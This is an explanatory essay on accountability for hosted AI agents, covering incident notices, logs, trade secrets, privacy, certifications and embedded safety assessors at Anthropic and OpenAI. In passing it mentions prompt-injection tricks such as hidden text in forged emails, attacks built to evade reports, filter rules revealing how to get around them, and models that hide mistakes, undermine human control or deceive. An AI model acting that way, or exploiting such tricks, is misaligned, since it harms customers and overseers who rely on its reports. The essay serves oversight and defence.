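Staged reports don't solve the problem of too many notices, and may make it worse by turning one report into three. The vendor needs a threshold, which it can set with a rough calculation. Suppose reading a notice and acting on it costs the retailer $15 in staff time. If there is a 5% chance that the thieves who robbed the florist will try the retailer next, and a warning would prevent a $3,000 loss, the notice is worth $150. If a strange failure in a laboratory test has a 0.1% chance of leading to the same loss,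 a notice about it is worth $3, which is less than it costs to handle.

The vendor should therefore send a direct notice about the thieves and put the test failure in a monthly summary. It won't know the real probabilities, but rough estimates are enough when the values differ by a factor of 50. The vendor shouldn't apply a threshold to incidents that affect a customer's own data or money, because it has an obvious interest in deciding that a leak is trivial. The GDPR takes the same approach to personal data.

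### Attackers and lawyers read reports too

If a report explained how to hide text in an email, other thieves would learn the trick from it. Sending the report only to customers wouldn't help much, since a thief can open an account. The vendor should assume that any notice sent to 10,000 businesses will become public, and write it accordingly. A notice can protect the retailer without describing the method, for example by saying "Ask for a photo with every claim until Friday." Anthropic's October report similarly left out the names of the organizations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

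Pustozerova and colleagues describe two less obvious dangers. An attacker who knows what vendors record could design an attack that doesn't show up in the reports. An attacker could also cause an incident to make a company disclose trade secrets in its report. To address these dangers, Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses, but they don't say where to draw the line. The second danger seems small for the kind of report in the table, because such a report contains little that a competitor could use.

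Legal exposure is probably the bigger deterrent. A vendor that tells 400 retailers about a faulty filter gives each of them evidence for a claim against it. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting and sharing incidents. A report can also create duties for the customer. Once a vendor tells a retailer about a leak of shoppers' data, the retailer has 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the regulator.

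Pustozerova and colleagues suggest learning from aviation. EU aviation rules require people to report some safety problems and let them report others voluntarily. The rules also protect people who report and require authorities to remove identifying details, so a duty to report can coexist with leniency. But the protection is mainly for pilots, mechanics and other staff, and doesn't release an airline from paying injured passengers. The rules are therefore a better model for encouraging a vendor's engineers to report problems than for excusing the vendor from its customers' claims.

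As a compromise, a contract could state that a notice is not an admission of fault but let the customer use the facts in it. That would make the vendor somewhat less reluctant to report, without making the retailer pay for 31 bad refunds. The contract could also let the retailer recover more if the vendor knew about a fault and didn't report it, so that the vendor wouldn't save money by staying silent.

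### Sharing incidents between customers

A florist that has just lost $3,000 may not want its competitors to know, and it gains nothing from warning them because its money is already gone. But if the vendor has 1,000 customers and thieves are equally likely to start with any of them, each customer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the first victim, and would otherwise benefit from someone else's report. Most customers should therefore be willing to accept a standard term that lets the vendor share incidents without naming the victim, if they are asked before anyone has been robbed.

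Removing the florist's name may not conceal who it is. "A florist in Galway lost $3,000 over the Valentine's Day weekend" could identify the shop to everyone in the local trade. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing descriptions with categories broad enough that each contains a good number of reports. The vendor might then report "a small retailer, forged emails, loss under $10,000". But a category that is too broad, such as "a business had a security problem", would make the warning useless.

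A vendor with 12 customers may be unable to keep a victim anonymous when it reports an attack. It could still describe how the attack worked and leave out the victim's type of business, location and loss, since other customers mostly need to know what to look for.

Sharing incident information is harder when the weakness is in the model, because customers of other vendors that use the model are also at risk. Ezell and colleagues found no secure system for exchanging detailed incident data between organizations. Public databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs, and companies keep their own records private. California's SB 53 requires yearly anonymized summaries starting in 2027, but these will cover only critical safety incidents and will come too late to help stop an attack.

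The model developer is best placed to warn vendors about these weaknesses because it knows which vendors use the model. If one vendor discovers that a kind of forged email fools the model, it can tell the developer, which can alert the others without naming the one that reported it. Each vendor would then have to test its own agent and warn its customers if the agent fails. Some agents may pass because a filter or an approval step already blocks the trick.

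## When may a vendor withhold information, and can independent assessors fill the gap?

A vendor that warns the retailer about thefts from a florist will leave out the florist's name. It may also want to omit details from action logs and change notices to protect other customers, its own trade secrets or the people named in the records. These reasons often justify removing a detail but rarely justify withholding a whole record. When a whole record is justifiably withheld, an independent assessor may be able to examine it on the customer's behalf.

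### Other customers' data

Most hosted agents serve many businesses from the same computers. A vendor might keep every customer's runs in one database and put a customer number on each entry. When the retailer asks for its log, the software returns only the entries with the retailer's number. A vendor that shows customers their own runs on a dashboard must already filter out other customers' runs, so it can't plausibly claim that a downloadable log of the same runs would expose another customer's data.

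Some records contain data from more than one customer. If a server crashes while handling 40 runs for 12 businesses, the crash file may contain fragments of all 40. The vendor can withhold the file and tell one of those businesses, a retailer, that three of its runs failed at 2:10 p.m.

Filtering by customer number can also let another business's data through. If a fault makes the florist's agent open the retailer's refund policy, the policy's text ends up in the florist's log under the florist's number. The retailer should learn that its policy leaked, and the florist should learn that its agent followed the wrong rules. The vendor could send both businesses an account of the run and remove the policy's text from the florist's copy.

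A programmer might also forget the filter in one query. If the vendor encrypts each customer's entries with a separate key, a customer who receives another customer's entry by mistake can't read it.

### Trade secrets

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law uses a similar test. A vendor's system prompt could easily qualify, but the agent's request to pay $60 for order 5512 is very unlikely to, because the agent sent it to the retailer's own payment account.

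| Item | What a rival could learn from it | What the vendor could give the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's tool calls and their results | Very little | Everything |
| Documents the retailer uploaded | Nothing about the vendor | The text and version the agent read |
| System prompt | How the vendor gets reliable work from the model | The rules that affect refunds, in summary |
| Routing rule | How the vendor saves money on models | A general description, and the model's name in each run |
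| Safety filter's rules | How to get around the filter | The fact that the filter blocked a request, and the broad reason |

Even the last column reveals something about how the vendor's system works. If each log entry names the model, the retailer could compare a month's 150,000 refunds and work out much of the routing rule. But it would learn only how the vendor routes refunds like its own, and it needs the model's name to tell whether a cheaper model caused its errors. GSA made a similar compromise when it stopped asking contractors for trade secrets but kept asking for summaries of an agent's steps.

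Secrecy is hardest to defend when it hides an instruction that works against the customer. Suppose the vendor's system prompt tells the agent to offer store credit through a partner that pays the vendor a commission. The log would show the offers but not the reason for them. The retailer has a good claim to know about that instruction, and the vendor has no competitive reason to hide it. An assessor who could read the whole prompt would find it. The same goes for the model's raw reasoning, which developers withhold for partly similar reasons.

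### Shoppers, staff and deleted records

Shoppers' privacy gives the vendor little reason to refuse the retailer a log, because the retailer already holds the shoppers' details and decides how to use them. Privacy does limit what the log should contain, because the GDPR allows companies to process only the personal data they need for a purpose. An investigator needs the order number in the log but rarely the home address, which the retailer can look up.

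Logs also record employees. A clerk who approves 200 refunds a day leaves 200 time stamps, and a manager could use them to rank clerks by speed. Laws on workplace monitoring may then apply. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an engineer's private messages on a work account and then fired him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania, partly because Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand. In Germany, a works council, which represents staff, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can track how people work. New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, phone or internet use.

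These rules bind the retailer as an employer, so they don't entitle the vendor to withhold the log. The retailer can comply by telling its clerks about the log, replacing their names with codes and limiting who can match the codes to names.

A shopper may also ask the retailer to erase personal data. Deleting an entry would break a hash chain, but the company that keeps the log can encrypt each shopper's details with a separate key and destroy the key on request. Nobody can then read the details, and the chain still passes its checks.

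A sharper conflict arises when customers want a full log but also want the vendor to promise to delete their text as soon as a run ends. The vendor can do both if it sends each entry to the customer during the run and then deletes its own copy. UiPath, which sells automation software, describes a less strict arrangement in *Auditing LLM interactions*. Administrators can see what one of its products sent to language models and what came back. The entries stay visible for 60 days, and customers can export them to keep them longer.

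If the retailer's server fails for an hour, however, neither company would have a record of about 208 refunds. The vendor therefore has to hold entries until the retailer confirms receipt, and the contract should state how long that can take. If the vendor discovers a fault later, it would also have to ask every customer to search its own log, which some customers, such as a florist, might not know how to do. Customers who insist on zero retention give up most of the vendor's help with old incidents.

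### Security and cost

At 5,000 refunds a day, a year's log covers about 1.8 million refunds. Without the log, a thief would have to break into both the retailer's database and its mail system to get the same information. A carelessly designed log may also contain passwords and access tokens, which would let the thief use the agent's accounts.

HITRUST, an organization that certifies companies' security, has drafted a requirement for AI systems to log the exact input and output, the time, the user's account, the origin of the request and the model's version. It also expects companies to protect and sanitize the logs, which can conflict with recording the exact input. If a shopper types a card number into an emailed complaint, an exact copy will include it. For refunds, it makes sense to remove card numbers and tokens before writing the log entry, since nobody needs them to work out why the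 agent paid.

The retailer's copy gives attackers a second target. But withholding it doesn't eliminate the risk, because the vendor's own copy also covers other customers and is the more attractive target.

Storage costs depend mostly on whether the vendor keeps every prompt, since each prompt in a run repeats the text of the one before it. If the first prompt takes up b kilobytes, each tool call and its result add s kilobytes, and a run makes n calls to the model, the prompts take up:

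total = n × b + s × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

For the kettle refund, n is 5. If b is 20 and s is 3, the total is 100 + 30 = 130 kilobytes. At that size, the retailer's 1,825,000 refunds a year would fill about 237 gigabytes. Storing the full year's data would cost about $4.75 a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. If the vendor stores only the text that each step adds, a run uses 32 kilobytes and the monthly cost falls to about $1.17.

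Long runs need much more storage if the vendor keeps full prompts. With the same figures, a run with 500 model calls would produce 384 megabytes of full prompts but only 1.5 megabytes of new text. At 100 such runs a day, storing a year of full prompts would cost about $280 a month. The vendor can avoid nearly all of that cost by storing each piece of text once.

Storage is therefore a poor reason for a vendor to refuse logs. The vendor could more reasonably object to the staff time involved, especially if a customer wants an engineer to reconstruct a run by hand, and could fairly charge for that work.

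### What certificates cover

A vendor that won't show its customers something often offers an outside auditor's report instead. Three kinds are common or may become so.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Whether the vendor's security controls worked over a period of months | How the vendor manages the risks of AI | How an agent behaves under attack, and the controls around it |
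| Who examines the vendor | An accounting firm | A certification body | AIUC, which tests the agent, and an auditor that AIUC accredits |
| Possible finding | The vendor closes former employees' accounts promptly | Someone has to assess the risks before a new model goes live | The agent resisted most attempts to trick it |
| What the retailer still wouldn't know | Which policy the agent read | Whether the new model misreads this retailer's policy | Whether the agent handled this retailer's refunds correctly |

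SOC 2 reports can include criteria other than security, such as whether a system processes data accurately, but the vendor chooses which to add. Auditors usually test samples. An auditor might check 25 former employees' accounts without examining any of the agent's runs for customers.

The quality of these reports also varies. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, discusses allegations about SOC 2 reports obtained through Delve, a company that helps others with compliance. Delve disputed the criticism and said customers can choose their own auditors. IANS advises Delve's customers to confirm in writing that the auditors designed and ran their own tests.

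The American Institute of CPAs, which sets the rules for SOC 2, has told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for warning signs. If a firm's timelines seem unreasonably short, reviewers may compare about five of its reports and look for identical risk assessments or sample sizes, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Another article in the journal warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if a company selling compliance software limits the auditor's ability to set the audit's scope or obtain evidence.

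The AIUC-1 certification comes closest to what the retailer wants, because it concerns agents. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the tests include prompt injections, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the separate audit of a company's policies and operations.

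AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit for certification and with which tools. A vendor could get certification for an agent that only answers questions and sell another that pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zack Korman, who reported the gap in Copilot's logs, sees conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That is a reasonable answer for insured losses, but a fault that hurts only shoppers might never lead to a claim.

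Under the standard's logging control, as copied on myctrl.tools, a site that lists security controls, vendors should record inputs, processing steps and outputs in enough detail to investigate an incident. Typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or example entries, and the check is done every 12 months. The faulty Copilot logs might well have passed, because the settings and most of the entries looked normal.

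### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, two model developers began giving outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

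OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares its role to contract work. The table lists the terms of three of the arrangements, based on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

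| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine human control | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report, without results on internal-only models |
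| Redaction | Within preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors can disclose that redactions affected their work. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it approves the staff Transluce sends. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

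Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay protects customers from attackers who would read the report, but meanwhile customers keep using a model that OpenAI and the assessors know is faulty.

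Anthropic compares its assessors to bank examiners who work inside the bank. But the law requires the largest US banks to admit their examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and could presumably stop inviting them. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support this kind of evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

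### What an assessor can and can't tell the public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what independent assessments can produce. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, but they can see how much they are taking on trust.

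The assessment also checked a public claim against a private one. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An assessor could similarly compare a vendor's public claim that its agent gets 95% of refunds right with what the vendor reports privately.

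Assessors can review redactions too. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted original and considered the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

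Adding an assessor means one more organization holds secrets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

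### Can customers rely on findings made for someone else?

The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly examine whether a developer can control its own models, whereas a retailer wants to know whether a vendor's agent follows a refund policy. The answers overlap a little. If Apollo Research found that a model hides its mistakes, a vendor using that model should check its refund agent for the same fault. But the retailer would learn almost nothing from a good result about the vendor's harness, tools or logs.

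Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly told EconoTimes that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness, and that a good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She added that assessing a complete agent is still expensive.

Before relying on an assessment, the retailer should check that it covered the same agent and model version and addressed a question close to the retailer's own. Transluce's ban on publishing results for internal-only models matters less to the retailer than to the public, since customers use released models.

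As far as public announcements show, no assessor currently works inside a refund agent's vendor on behalf of the vendor's customers, but such an arrangement could work. Suppose an assessor picks 300 runs at random and compares the vendor's internal records with the logs that customers received. If 1% of logs omit a tool call, the assessor has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one faulty log. If the assessment costs $200,000 and the vendor has 10,000 customers, the cost is $20 per customer.

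A florist still needs its own log, because an assessor can learn little about any one customer from the same sample. If the runs are spread evenly across customers, there is only about a 3% chance that the sample includes any of that florist's runs. If a fault affects 0.2% of runs, perhaps because only a few shops use a certain payment processor, the assessor has a 45% chance of finding it.

An assessor that depends on the vendor for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so Charnock and colleagues recommend against significant commercial ties and against payments that depend on the assessment's result. They also suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating staff and making assessors wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. A trade association could also hire the assessor on behalf of small shops, with the vendor's agreement.

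### Who should see what

| Information | Best reader | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, results, approvals and policy versions in the customer's own runs | Customer | Only the retailer knows whether a refund matched what it wanted |
| Whether logs are complete and the filter between customers works | Assessor | Checking this requires access to the vendor's systems and many customers' runs |
| Full system prompt, routing rule and raw reasoning | Assessor, with a summary for the customer | An assessor can look for harmful instructions without giving rivals the text |
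| Other customers' runs | Vendor, and an assessor where a check requires them | The retailer needs the warning that comes out of them, not the records |
| Model weights, training methods and a filter's exact rules | Developer or vendor, and assessors of those systems | They would help rivals or attackers, and the retailer couldn't do much with them |

The first row is the only one where an assessor can't substitute for the business. An assessor could confirm from the log that the agent refunded the whole $240 set, but only the retailer could say whether it wanted that and ask the shopper to return the difference.

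Vendors could also adopt METR's practice of disclosing what a report leaves out. If a log entry reads "filter rule withheld", the retailer knows that a filter acted and can ask an assessor about it. Without that entry, the retailer can't tell whether the vendor withheld information or the log is faulty.
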